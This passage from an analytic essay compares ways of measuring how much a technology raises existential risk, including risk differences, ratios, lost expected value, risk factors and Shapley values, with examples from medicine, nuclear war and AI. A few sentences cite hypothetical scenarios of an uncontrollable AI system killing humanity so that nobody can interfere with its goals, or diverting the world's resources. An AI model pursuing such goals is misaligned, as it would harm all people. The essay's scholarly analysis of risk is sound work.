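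Sprenger also objects that adding an irrelevant outcome doesn't change the ratio. A painkiller that relieves headaches but doesn't affect cholesterol is, by the ratio, just as strong a cause of "the headache goes and cholesterol falls" as of "the headache goes", because the chance of lower cholesterol cancels out. A doctor relying on the ratio might therefore prescribe the painkiller for cholesterol. Sprenger makes a similar objection to the fraction of survival chance lost. If T removes 1.1% of our chance of surviving, it also removes 1.1% of our chance of surviving and seeing Barcelona win the Champions League. For survival, at least, this seems harmless, because it doesn't suggest that T is bad for Barcelona in particular.

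These arguments support using the difference only if we want to know what intervening would change. Sprenger considers an assassin who poisons a king's wine while a reliable second assassin waits to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks and dies. The poison barely changed his chance of dying, but in an obvious sense it was a strong cause of his death. We would measure strength in that sense by the chance of the effect given the cause, which for a technology is p1 alone. People seem to be thinking of p1 if they call a technology an existential risk because "it could kill us all" and wouldn't change their minds on learning that something else would probably kill us anyway.

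### Counting the survivors

The case for measuring a risk increase as the fraction of survival chance lost goes back to Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician. In 1958, she argued that a harmful exposure such as smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so we should measure its effect as a fraction of those people (Huitfeldt 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). This argument assumes that smoking never saves anyone. To apply the measure to humanity, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, 900 of which avoid catastrophe without T. If T causes catastrophe in ten of those 900 and prevents it in none of the other 100, it removes 10/900, or about 1.1%, of our chance of survival.

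*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making* (Parkkinen, 2025) illustrates the advantage with Russian roulette. In the example, researchers don't know how the game works and can only compare the death rates of players and non-players. One round has a one in six chance of killing a player. If 1% of people would die of other causes during the study, 17.5% of the players die, a difference of 16.5 points. If 10% would die of other causes, 25% of the players die, a difference of only 15 points. The ratio of the two death rates falls from 17.5 to 2.5. But in both cases the players lose exactly one sixth of their chance of survival, because the revolver is equally deadly.

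Researchers who applied the first group's 16.5-point increase to the second group would predict 26.5% deaths instead of 25%. Forecasters can make the same mistake when they apply a percentage-point increase estimated for a quiet decade to a dangerous one. If T kills independently of other causes, they should carry over the fraction by which T reduces the chance of survival, then calculate the percentage-point increase for the new baseline.

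*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) shows that which measure stays stable depends on how a cause operates. The fraction of survival chance lost stays the same if the cause is enough to produce the harm in certain cases, and those cases are equally common whatever the baseline risk. Other causes are a necessary ingredient in some of the ways the harm can happen. Suppose half the ways in which a war could destroy humanity require T. In a peaceful world, the risk might be 2% with T and 1% without it, and in a hostile world 20% and 10%. The attributable share is 50% in both worlds, while the difference grows from 1 percentage point to 10.

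Huitfeldt thinks causes of the second kind are rare in medicine, and suggests an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors never took modern drugs, so a gene that causes an allergic reaction to one could survive without doing any harm. That explanation doesn't apply to technologies. A missile, for instance, is necessary for any catastrophe in which a warhead has to reach another continent quickly. Predicting how the danger from a technology will change as the world changes therefore requires asking how it would do its damage.

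### The loss of lifespan

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, measures danger in time. Suppose N people or machines can each end civilisation, and each has the same chance P of doing so in any year, independently of the rest. The median lifespan of civilisation, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is then

> ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization's median lifespan is 231 years. Adding one more person or machine with the same chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at nearly every mental task,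 might matter no more than one extra biologist, and that preventing engineered plagues should come first.

Yet the extra machine removes 0.01% of civilisation's chance of surviving a century, whether there are already 3,000 biologists or 30,000. It shortens civilisation's expected lifespan by less in the second case only because that lifespan was already shorter. Like the ratio, the lifespan measure can therefore make a danger look small because other dangers are large.

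Sotos also considers a much more dangerous superintelligence, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and calculates that it would be as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. Adding it to 3,000 biologists cuts civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. But Sotos also estimates that 180,000 people have sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the median lifespan would be 3.8 years, and the same superintelligence would shorten it by only about ten months. So whether the superintelligence is unimportant depends on how much risk the biologists already pose. If governments did as Sotos recommends and made engineered plagues nearly impossible, the superintelligence would shorten the median lifespan by centuries instead of months.

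Sotos makes clear that the figures of 3,000 people and one in a million are assumptions. Sotos also counts any profound loss of technological capacity as an end of civilisation, which is a lower severity threshold than Ord's or Greaves's.

### The loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event can therefore be a catastrophe without making a good future impossible. If a totalitarian regime takes over and leaves humanity a slight hope of escape, and that hope later disappears, they count two existential catastrophes, because each event removes most of the expected value that was left. If humanity escapes instead, the takeover was still a catastrophe, and the escape is an "existential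 eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

By Greaves's test, the loss must be more than a fraction α, perhaps 90% or 50%, of what immediate extinction would take away. She and Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply their definitions to events such as takeovers, and do not calculate when an invention would qualify, but it takes only a little algebra. Suppose that the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it goes extinct, and that nobody saw the invention coming. Its arrival lowers the expected value of the future from (1 − p0)V to (1 − p1)V, so it is an existential catastrophe if

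> (1 − p0)V − (1 − p1)V > α(1 − p0)V

Dividing both sides by (1 − p0)V gives

> (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) > α

One measure is the fraction of the baseline chance of survival that an invention removes. The invention counts as a catastrophe in itself only if this fraction exceeds a threshold, α. With a baseline risk of 10% and an α of 50%, the invention must raise the risk above 55%. With an α of 90%, it must raise the risk above 91%.

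Very few people think any existing technology is that dangerous, but a less dangerous one may still be an existential risk. Suppose an invention raises the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 11%. Inventing it removes only 1.1% of expected value, so the invention isn't itself a catastrophe. But it adds one percentage point to the chance that a catastrophe will follow, which may be enough to make it an existential risk. Setting θ equal to α would require an existential risk to be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe.

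Several inventions can together amount to a catastrophe even if none does alone. If each of four inventions removes a fifth of the remaining chance of survival, together they remove 59% of the original chance. With a threshold α of 50%, they pass the test only when counted together.

Changes in expected value track changes in extinction risk only if survival always has the same value. Suppose an invention raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 20% but makes the future twice as good if we survive. The expected value of the future rises from 0.9V to 1.6V. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, this might well be an existential eucatastrophe, even though the invention doubles the chance of extinction. Expected value is therefore a poor measure of danger alone, because benefits can offset the added risk.

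### Inventions that everyone expects

An invention that people already expect barely changes expected value when it arrives. Suppose a technology T raises the risk from 10% to 60%. If T comes as a complete surprise, it removes 56% of our chance of survival and is an existential catastrophe when α is 50%. But if people were already 90% sure it would come, they would have put the total risk at 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. Its arrival then raises the risk from 55% to 60%, which removes only 11% of the chance of survival. If they had been certain, its arrival would remove none.

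Greaves's "problem of old catastrophes" is similar. A permanent dictatorship that everybody has known about for years no longer lowers expected value, because people's probabilities already account for it. Greaves compares this to a familiar puzzle about scientific evidence. If evidence supports a theory by making it more probable, then a fact scientists already knew can't support a new theory, yet it often seems to. She thinks that puzzle must have a good answer, and that a similar answer will work for catastrophes.

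Her suggestion to use the probabilities from before the event works better for a sudden takeover than for an invention that has been predicted for decades. By the day before the invention arrives, people may already have lost most of their hope for the future. We would have to use the probabilities from before anyone expected it, and that time may have no clear date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities instead of ones based on evidence, but the difficulty remains if the invention was nearly bound to happen. They make a similar point about good events, saying that the rise of intelligence may have been an existential eucatastrophe to the extent that it wasn't inevitable.

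The philosopher Patrick Suppes's measure of causal strength has the same feature. It is the chance of the effect given the cause, minus the overall chance of the effect. If q is the probability of the cause, this equals (1 − q)(p1 − p0). For the technology that people are 90% sure will come, it gives 0.1 × 50, or 5 points, which is the same rise from 55% to 60%. Sprenger objects that a drug's strength would then depend on how many patients the researchers chose to treat. Out of 150 patients, its maximum strength would be one third if they treated 100 and two thirds if they treated 50. Eells's difference avoids this by comparing the presence of the cause with its absence. For the same reason, a claim about how dangerous a technology is should compare the risk if it arrives with the risk if it doesn't, however sure we are that it will.

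### Objections, and what each measure is good for

The best argument for using the difference is that we need it to make decisions. Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, prove this for medical treatments, assuming that we want to maximise expected utility. The more expensive of two treatments is worth choosing only if it raises the chance of recovery by more than its extra cost divided by the value of recovering. The same rule works for banning a technology. If a ban would lose benefits worth 0.2% of the value of humanity's survival, it is worth having when it lowers the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. Knowing only that the technology doubles the risk isn't enough to decide, because preventing a rise from 1% to 2% would justify the ban but preventing a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% wouldn't.

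Ratios also mislead people. In the Helsinki Heart Study, a drug reduced the rate of heart disease from 4.1% to 2.7%. In an experiment that Sprenger and Stegenga describe, doctors were much more likely to prescribe the drug if they read that it reduced the risk by 34% than if they read that it reduced it by 1.4 percentage points. Stating the baseline risk may not be enough to prevent the mistake. In another study, researchers told patients that they had a 50% chance of dying within a year and that a medicine would halve it. Only 28% worked out that the medicine would save 25 people in every hundred, and 48% thought it would save 50. A headline that says a technology "doubles the risk of extinction" could mislead readers in the same way, especially if it leaves out the baseline.

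Parkkinen points out that the difference treats every percentage point as equally important, so going from 0% to 1% counts the same as going from 50% to 51%. Some people would reasonably care more about the first. The difference also gives a strange answer when catastrophe is already almost certain. If the baseline is 99.5%, nothing can add a full percentage point, so with a θ of one point, even a machine certain to kill everyone would not be an existential risk. The same machine would score 100% if the increase were measured by the fraction of survival chance lost.

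That fraction, however, can make a small change look enormous. Raising the risk from 98% to 99% removes half of humanity's remaining chance of survival. This is a good description of what people in that world stand to lose, but a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing the increase, which is still one percentage point. The fraction is also harder to interpret if the technology prevents some catastrophes while causing others, because those it prevents offset some of those it causes. It is best used to measure how deadly a technology is in itself. When the baseline risk is low, the fraction is so close to the difference in risk that the choice between them hardly matters.

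The attributable share helps explain where a risk comes from. Sprenger and Stegenga otherwise argue against relative measures, but accept that these measures may help attribute outcomes to causes. If 4% of patients die without a drug and 1% die with it, then going without the drug accounts for three quarters of the deaths among those who don't take it. Similarly, someone explaining a catastrophe afterwards would want to know how much of the risk had come from T. But the attributable share can be large even when the risk is tiny. If the risk is one in a billion with T and zero without it, T has an attributable share of 100%.

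Stegenga proposes giving priority to absolute measures. Hoefer and Krauss reply, in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, that researchers should report both absolute and relative ones. Parkkinen would rather have researchers report the risks themselves. Readers who know that the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a technology and 11% with it can calculate all four measures, but if they are told only that the technology adds 10% to the risk, they can't tell whether the risk rises to 11% or to 20%.

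## Direct causes, indirect causes and causes that act together

Two technologies can each raise the chance of existential catastrophe from 10% to 11% in different ways. One might be able to kill everyone by itself, while the other might only make wars more likely or leave governments too busy to stop a plague. Many people would call the first an existential risk but hesitate over the second, even though both increase the risk by the same amount. A catastrophe also often needs several technologies at once, in which case the figure for each technology includes the same percentage point.

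### Two routes to extinction

A global catastrophe can cause human extinction directly, by killing everybody at once, or indirectly, by leaving survivors who can no longer keep humanity going. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Defence in depth against human extinction*. Their examples of direct causes are a gamma-ray burst that hits the entire planet and a deadly toxin that spreads through the atmosphere. Vold and Harris adopt the distinction and add that a direct risk has to be able to reach everyone.

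Nuclear explosions alone probably couldn't kill everyone, since many people live far from any likely target. But a nuclear war could make large areas uninhabitable. Food and other essentials would then run short, and humanity might die out over some years. Vold and Harris therefore treat extinction by nuclear war as mainly an indirect risk. They think this partly explains why experts' estimates of that risk are low.

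AI is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe an AI system that wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its goals, and call this a direct risk. Vold and Harris discuss much the same danger, a powerful system that people can't control, and call it indirect. They suggest that the difference is whether the system kills people deliberately, but a system that does so might still use a virus or a famine.

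*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to effective altruists, argues against the distinction between direct and indirect causes. In one example, a nuclear war kills everyone except one person, who then trips on a rock and falls off a cliff. Nobody would blame the rock. The talk concedes that the example is absurd, but very few of the risks that people call direct would kill the last survivor. A more realistic example is a deadly pandemic that spreads only because of international trade. Governments cut transport to stop it, and the cuts combine with a changing climate to cause famines. If it takes both the disease and the famines to cause extinction, neither is obviously the direct cause.

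The distinction is still useful for planning a defence. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads to the whole world, and being resilient enough to survive it. A gamma-ray burst would leave no time for the second layer, while a ten-year famine would leave a good deal of time for the second and third.

### What an indispensable role leaves out

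Vold and Harris's "sine qua non" test is whether AI would be a but-for cause of the catastrophe. Some of the roles they have in mind are indirect. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side having missiles that would survive a first strike, and many of these are on submarines. If AI made it possible to track the submarines, a country might be tempted to strike first in a crisis, or might fear that its enemy was about to. AI would then be one of several causes of the catastrophe, and people would be killed by weapons that have existed for decades.

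This test determines whether AI was indispensable to a catastrophe, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk. Suppose AI exposes the submarines and brings about an existential catastrophe in one possible future out of a million. AI was indispensable in that future, and it adds 0.0001 percentage points to the risk. If the same thing happens in one future out of ten, AI was just as indispensable in each of those futures, but it adds ten percentage points.

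Nor does the test allow for net effects, since AI could be indispensable to some catastrophes and still prevent more than it causes.

Deterrence raises a further difficulty, because a system that can find submarines could do harm without existing. Vold and Harris cite the argument that a mistaken belief about an enemy's AI is itself destabilising. If a country launched its missiles because it wrongly believed its enemy had such a system, banning the system would not have prevented the launch. The launch depended on the belief, which people could hold for as long as the technology seemed possible.

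### Risk factors and great-power war

Ord offers a way to quantify indirect causes. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*), he explains that the usual list of existential risks is only one way to divide the total risk. It divides the total by what would destroy us, such as asteroids or engineered pandemics. We can also ask how much of the total risk would disappear without some background condition. He calls such a condition a risk factor, and he calls anything that lowers the total when there is more of it, as better education might, a security factor.

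Ord's main example is war between great powers, on the scale of the two world wars. He guesses that making such a war impossible for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the threat of great-power war accounts for about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. He gives the same estimate in *The Precipice*, where he calls it "more than a percentage point" and says it exceeds the contribution of all natural risks combined. He tells Wiblin and colleagues that people who worry about extinction may favor someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who works on relations between China and America, although the second problem is far larger.

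The button test is the removal test again, with war in place of a technology. It measures the *threat* of war, which is smaller than the effect of an actual one:

> reduction from removing the threat = P(war) × (risk if there is a war − risk if there isn't)

If the chance of war is 35% and the threat of war accounts for 1.7 percentage points, a war would add nearly five points. This assumes that the threat does harm only if a war breaks out. Ord's reasons suggest that the threat does harm even without a war, since countries that merely fear one also cooperate less and build more weapons.

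The figure of 35% is a later estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare. His *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, published under the name poppinfresh (2022), traces the paths from great-power rivalry to existential catastrophe and estimates the probability of each step. He estimated a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war leads to an existential catastrophe by the end of the century. He attributes more than 99% of this risk to weapons not yet invented, which he thinks are more likely than not to appear. If there is a war, he gives a 30% to 70% chance that someone will use them and a 0.5% to 25% chance that their use will end in existential catastrophe. Without a war, the ranges are 5% to 30% and 0.1% to 15%.

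That last pair matters because some of the danger from new weapons would remain if the great powers never fought. For example, figures within his ranges could give the weapons a 60% chance of appearing, and the two later steps chances of 50% and 5% if there is a war, or 15% and 3% if there isn't. The risk would then be 1.5% with a war and about 0.3% without one. At a 35% chance of war, the total risk would be 0.7%, and abolishing war would remove only about 0.4 percentage points of it.

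Clare notes that his result lines up well with Ord's, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the two estimates rest on different effects. Ord's is based on the better cooperation and reduced weapon-building he expects in a world without the threat of war. Clare describes both effects but is so unsure of their size that he leaves international tension out of his model. He also warns that more research could change some of his probabilities tenfold, and reports that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model because it has no feedback loops and omits smaller states.

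A later profile, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century, and treats the effects of tension separately. It discusses a statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths since 1816. In this model, each war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, so fifty wars in a century would bring a 1.5% chance. According to the profile, this is too high because the model extrapolates to a war more than a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War. Marta, whose θ is a tenth of a percentage point, would count war as an existential risk at the top of the profile's range but not at the bottom. Joel, whose θ is five percentage points, would not count it on any of these estimates.

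A risk factor can also grow even if the weapons themselves don't change. In a later update to his book, Ord says the chance of nuclear war has risen. Removing nuclear weapons would therefore lower existential risk by more than it would have when he wrote the book.

Ord calls the idea of a risk factor dangerous because almost anything people already think important, such as good schools, has some bearing on humanity's survival. Someone who wanted to work on schools anyway can now say that they are reducing existential risk, and this draws effort away from neglected problems where it would do more. His worry is about how people choose their work, but it applies to labels too. If every influence on total risk were called an "existential risk", the term would no longer distinguish some influences from others.

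### Damage that builds up

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply Ord's term "risk factor" to the AI of 2022 and the years just after it. They define a risk factor as something that may not itself be an existential risk but can raise the chance of a catastrophe or weaken our ability to respond. One of their examples is the power of technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that struggles to regulate news may also struggle to regulate something more dangerous. They present this and the other paths they describe as hypotheses, which is enough to call AI a risk factor, but showing that it is a large one would require a numerical estimate of its effect.

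Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that such damage could end in an existential catastrophe without any superintelligent machine. She calls this slow build-up of smaller harms the *accumulative* hypothesis. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, for example by turning the world's resources to a goal that leaves no room for people.

Her illustration is set in 2040. By then, fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can get into critical networks through household devices. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow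 into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can quickly become global. That makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and the scenario ends before establishing whether anyone rebuilds.

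The two hypotheses are also closer than they first appear. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's remark that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Ord is describing the catastrophe itself, which could still have causes that built up over decades.

Slow damage makes it harder to say how much each harm contributes. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of her "critical thresholds" to other work, so the threshold in this example is invented. Suppose that society has ten serious weaknesses, and that a large cyberattack will permanently destroy it if it has at least six. Repairing any one weakness leaves nine, which is still enough for the attack to destroy society, so by the removal test none of the ten adds to the risk. If there were exactly six, repairing any one would save society, so the test would attribute the entire risk to each of them. If we instead treat "AI" as the cause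 of all ten and remove them together, the test attributes the entire risk to AI.

### Should directness matter?

In *Existential Risk is a single category*, Harth argues for ignoring how a technology raises the risk once we know by how much. The essay proposes asking how much something contributes to existential risk instead of whether it is one. No standard definition of existential risk mentions causes. The definitions specify a set of outcomes, so a dead world counts the same whether a bomb destroyed it directly or set off a chain of ten events that did. Someone who wants to prevent that outcome should care about an effect in proportion to its probability, however many steps are involved. Harth thinks that talk of "existential risk from X" leads people to ask the wrong question, which is how likely X is to be the easily recognised primary cause of the end of the world.

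History offers some support for this. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but Ord points out that nobody thought of nuclear winter until the early 1980s. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. For almost forty years, anyone looking for a direct mechanism would have considered the blast and fallout and missed what may be the main danger.

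A commenter on Harth's essay replied that direct effects are much easier to reason about, and that nobody can look more than fifty years ahead without ignoring some of a cause's effects. I think much of this is right. Suppose that a technology leads to extinction through five steps, each with a probability of 40%. The chance that all five happen is about 1%. It rises to about 3% if the true probability of each step is 50%, and falls to about 0.2% if it is 30%. An error of ten percentage points per step, which nobody could rule out, is enough to move the result across most thresholds that people might choose.

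Indirect effects are also less stable. If a technology endangers us only by making engineered plagues more likely, good vaccines could remove almost all the risk it adds, whereas a machine that can kill everyone by itself stays dangerous whatever happens elsewhere. These are reasons to put a wider range around the estimate for an indirect cause and to revise it more often, but not to lower it, because the estimate could be too low as well as too high.

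Electricity is a harder case for Harth's view. Without it there would be no ballistic missiles, no machines that make DNA and no AI, so removing it might reduce the risk from human technology more than removing any one weapon would. Yet it would be odd to call electricity an existential risk. A rule that counted only direct causes would exclude electricity, but on Vold and Harris's classification it would also exclude nuclear weapons and probably most of what they fear from AI.

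It is better to treat electricity as part of the baseline than to exclude it because its effect on the risk is indirect. No government is choosing between a world with electricity and one without it. Its net effect on the risk is unclear, because it also runs hospitals, telescopes that look for asteroids and refrigerators that keep vaccines cold. If we did discover that electricity raised the risk by more than θ on balance, that would be a serious finding, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss it because the effect was indirect.

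### Two technologies and four percentage points

The distinction between direct and indirect causes doesn't help when two technologies act together. The first column of figures below could describe an AI system that can design a deadly virus and a laboratory that can make one. Neither is dangerous without the other. The second column could describe two laboratories that can each make the virus from a design that is already public. Anyone turned away by one laboratory will go to the other.

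| Technologies present | Risk if both are needed | Risk if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| Only the first | 1% | 5% |
| Only the second | 1% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

If both technologies are needed to raise the risk, removing either one lowers it from 5% to 1%. Each has a risk increase of four percentage points and an attributable share of 80%, so the two shares add up to 160%. If either technology is enough, removing only one leaves the risk at 5%. Each then has a risk increase of zero, although together they raise the risk from 1% to 5%.

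A total of 160% can be correct, because the shares of harm attributed to causes that act together need not add up to 100%. Phenylketonuria is a well-known medical example. Children with this condition inherit an inability to break down phenylalanine, which most protein contains. They suffer brain damage on an ordinary diet but largely avoid it on a special one. Since all of the damage depends on both the gene and the diet, each can be assigned 100% of it, for a total of 200%.

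The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained such cases in 1976. He defined a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable. Each condition is a *component cause*, and if one is missing, the rest of the set is not sufficient. Textbooks draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its component causes as slices. An outcome can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can appear in more than one.

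When the catastrophe requires both technologies, they are slices of one pie. A third slice stands for everything else it requires, such as somebody who wants to release the virus. When either technology is enough, there are two pies, each with one technology and the same third slice. In any future that contains the third slice, both pies are complete, so the catastrophe has two sufficient causes. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The king with two assassins is a similar case, but his second assassin only waits in reserve. If both had poured a fatal dose into the wine, his death would have been overdetermined, and leaving out either dose would not have saved him.

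Two technologies overdetermine a catastrophe only in futures where each would cause it on its own. Suppose each would end humanity in four out of a hundred possible futures. If these are the same four futures, removing one technology prevents no catastrophes. If they are eight different futures, removing one prevents four. If the technologies share two futures, six end in catastrophe, and removing either technology prevents two. Each technology then adds two percentage points of risk, for a total of four, although the two together add six.

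Ord accepts that the contributions of his risk factors needn't add up to the total risk. Each of his magic buttons has its stated effect only if nobody has pressed another one first. Knowing that effect is enough for someone deciding whether to press a single button, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to say which technologies are existential risks. Suppose two technologies together add four points to the chance of catastrophe, and θ is three points. Both technologies qualify if the catastrophe requires both, but neither qualifies if either one is enough to cause it.

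### The Shapley value

One can instead insist that the shares add up. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and the same method works for a joint danger. Imagine the technologies arriving one at a time, and credit each with the rise in risk when it arrives. Then average over every possible order. For technology *i* among *n* technologies, this comes to

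> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the risk when only the technologies in the set S are present, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*.

Two technologies can arrive in only two orders. If both are needed, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds four points, so each averages two points across the two orders. If either is enough, the first adds four and the second adds nothing, so each again averages two. With the partly overlapping pair, the first adds four and the second adds two, so each averages three. In every case, the shares add up to the whole increase.

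Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two members who make the same difference to every group must get the same share. A member who makes no difference to any group must get nothing. And when two separate ventures are combined, each member's share must equal the sum of that member's shares in the two ventures.

The result depends heavily on what we count as one technology, so listing the same equipment in more detail can change the shares. Suppose the laboratory in the first example needs two machines, one to make DNA and one to assemble the virus, and we list them separately. All three items are necessary, so each gets a third of the four points, and the AI system's share falls from 2 to 1.33. In the second example, suppose one of the two laboratories depends on two such machines, again listed separately. The other laboratory's share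 rises from 2 to 2.67, because in four of the six possible orders it comes before both machines are in place.

The list could also include many more than two or three causes. For the virus to cause a catastrophe, there must be a person willing to release it, a government that fails to stop them and a population without immunity. Including these would shrink the technologies' shares further. The method has no rule for whether to include them, and it treats a laboratory and a murderer alike if the catastrophe requires both.

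The Shapley value is also a poor guide to what to ban. It is two points in both columns of the table, yet banning one technology lowers the risk by four points in the first column and by nothing in the second. A government needs the removal figure if it can act on only one of the technologies, and the figure for the pair if it can act on both. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a burden, such as the cost of an insurance fund, where the shares have to add up to the total and the parties can agree in advance on who is included.

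### A war and then a virus

In an example from Harth's essay that combines these problems, nuclear weapons lead to a partial collapse of civilisation, which leads to an extremist group ending the world with an engineered virus. Harth thinks the question of whether this was existential risk from nuclear weapons or from bioterrorism is neither well defined nor important. Using numbers turns it into several well-defined questions.

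Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century and a 20% chance that extremists release an engineered virus. If released, the virus has a 1% chance of causing extinction if civilisation is intact and a 20% chance if a nuclear war has weakened it. Assume for simplicity that the war can't cause extinction by itself and that there are no other dangers. The total risk of extinction is then 0.58%. Without nuclear weapons it would be 0.2%, and without engineered viruses it would be zero.

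| Method | Nuclear weapons | Engineered viruses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the final cause | 0 points | 0.58 points | 0.58 points |
| Remove one and keep the other | 0.38 points | 0.58 points | 0.96 points |
| Shapley value | 0.19 points | 0.39 points | 0.58 points |

If we count only the final cause, nuclear weapons pose no existential risk, even though abolishing them would remove almost two thirds of the danger. They count as an existential risk under both of the other methods if we use Marta's θ of a tenth of a percentage point.

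The probabilities in this example are invented, and they are much higher than Clare's. If there is a great-power war, he puts the chance that a second disaster then causes extinction at about one in 10,000, compared with one in 25 in the example. He doubts that a war would be large enough to leave humanity so vulnerable without killing everyone, and he expects survivors to recover fairly quickly. He cites an analysis by Luisa Rodriguez of a disaster that leaves only 800,000 people alive. If they live in about 80 separate groups, the chance of extinction exceeds one in 5,000 only if each group has at least a 90% chance of dying out.

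Ord is also sceptical of "double catastrophes". If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. He thinks a stress on the world matters more when it increases a risk that is already large. He estimates the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Raising the AI risk by a tenth would add one percentage point, while a tenfold increase in the risk from natural pandemics, which he puts at one in 10,000, would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

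Both arguments are somewhat weaker if the disasters are connected. Clare uses the historical record to show that a second catastrophe would be unlikely to follow soon after the first, but the record contains no engineered viruses, and the people who might release one would be living through the aftermath of a nuclear war. Ord acknowledges that a correlation would make the argument stronger. In the example, if a war doubled the chance that extremists release the virus, the total risk would rise from 0.58% to 0.98%, and the part that depends on nuclear weapons would rise from 0.38 to 0.78 percentage points.

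## What words such as catalyst and contributor leave unsaid

In the example of a war followed by a virus, nuclear weapons add 0.38 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but few people would describe them by that number. They would be more likely to call them a contributor to existential risk, or a catalyst, driver, enabler or threat multiplier. Two people can agree on any of these words while holding very different estimates, because each word fits several different claims. Here are four of them, for a technology T in a world where the risk with T is 6%:

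| What the speaker may mean | Risk without T | Risk with T |
|---|---|---|
| T raises the risk, if only slightly | 5.99% | 6% |
| T accounts for a large share of the risk | 2% | 6% |
| Some catastrophes couldn't happen without T, though T prevents others | 6.5% | 6% |
| T would play a part in a catastrophe that would happen anyway | 6% | 6% |

Someone could call T a contributor in every row, even though the change in risk ranges from an increase of four percentage points to a decrease of half a point.

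### Contributors, drivers, enablers and multipliers

People sometimes put a number on a contribution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, reports that as of March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also cites Ord's estimate of one in six, with about 10 points from AI. AI is the main contributor in both estimates, at 60% of the total. But Joel, whose θ is five percentage points, would call AI an existential risk if he accepted Ord's figures but not the forecasters'.

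Even "3 percentage points" could be either AI's gross effect or its net effect, which is smaller if AI also prevents other catastrophes.

A contribution can also make no difference to the outcome. *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016) discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when it would have anyway. The philosopher Ned Hall once argued that flipping the switch was a cause of the arrival, because it contributed to the train's taking the right-hand track, which contributed to the arrival. He later accepted the common-sense view that it wasn't. Similarly, a new missile that replaces an equally deadly bomber may contribute to the end of the world without making a difference to whether it happens.

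How much a technology contributes also depends on whether we assess it as a whole or in parts. Vredenburgh finds some "fuzziness" in claims that AI is an existential threat, and points out that each decision to release a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk, while all the decisions together may add a great deal. A company could truthfully call its newest model a negligible contributor even if AI as a whole were the largest contributor.

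"Driver" sounds stronger, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has defined one version of it. In its 2021 assessment, the panel wrote that human influence was very likely the main driver of glacier retreat since the 1990s, using "main driver" to mean responsible for more than half of the change. Because this definition concerns only the share, it could apply to a very small change. Without "main", the word doesn't even indicate whether something raises or lowers the outcome. In the same assessment, the panel counts air pollution among the human drivers of temperature, although its particles mostly cool the planet.

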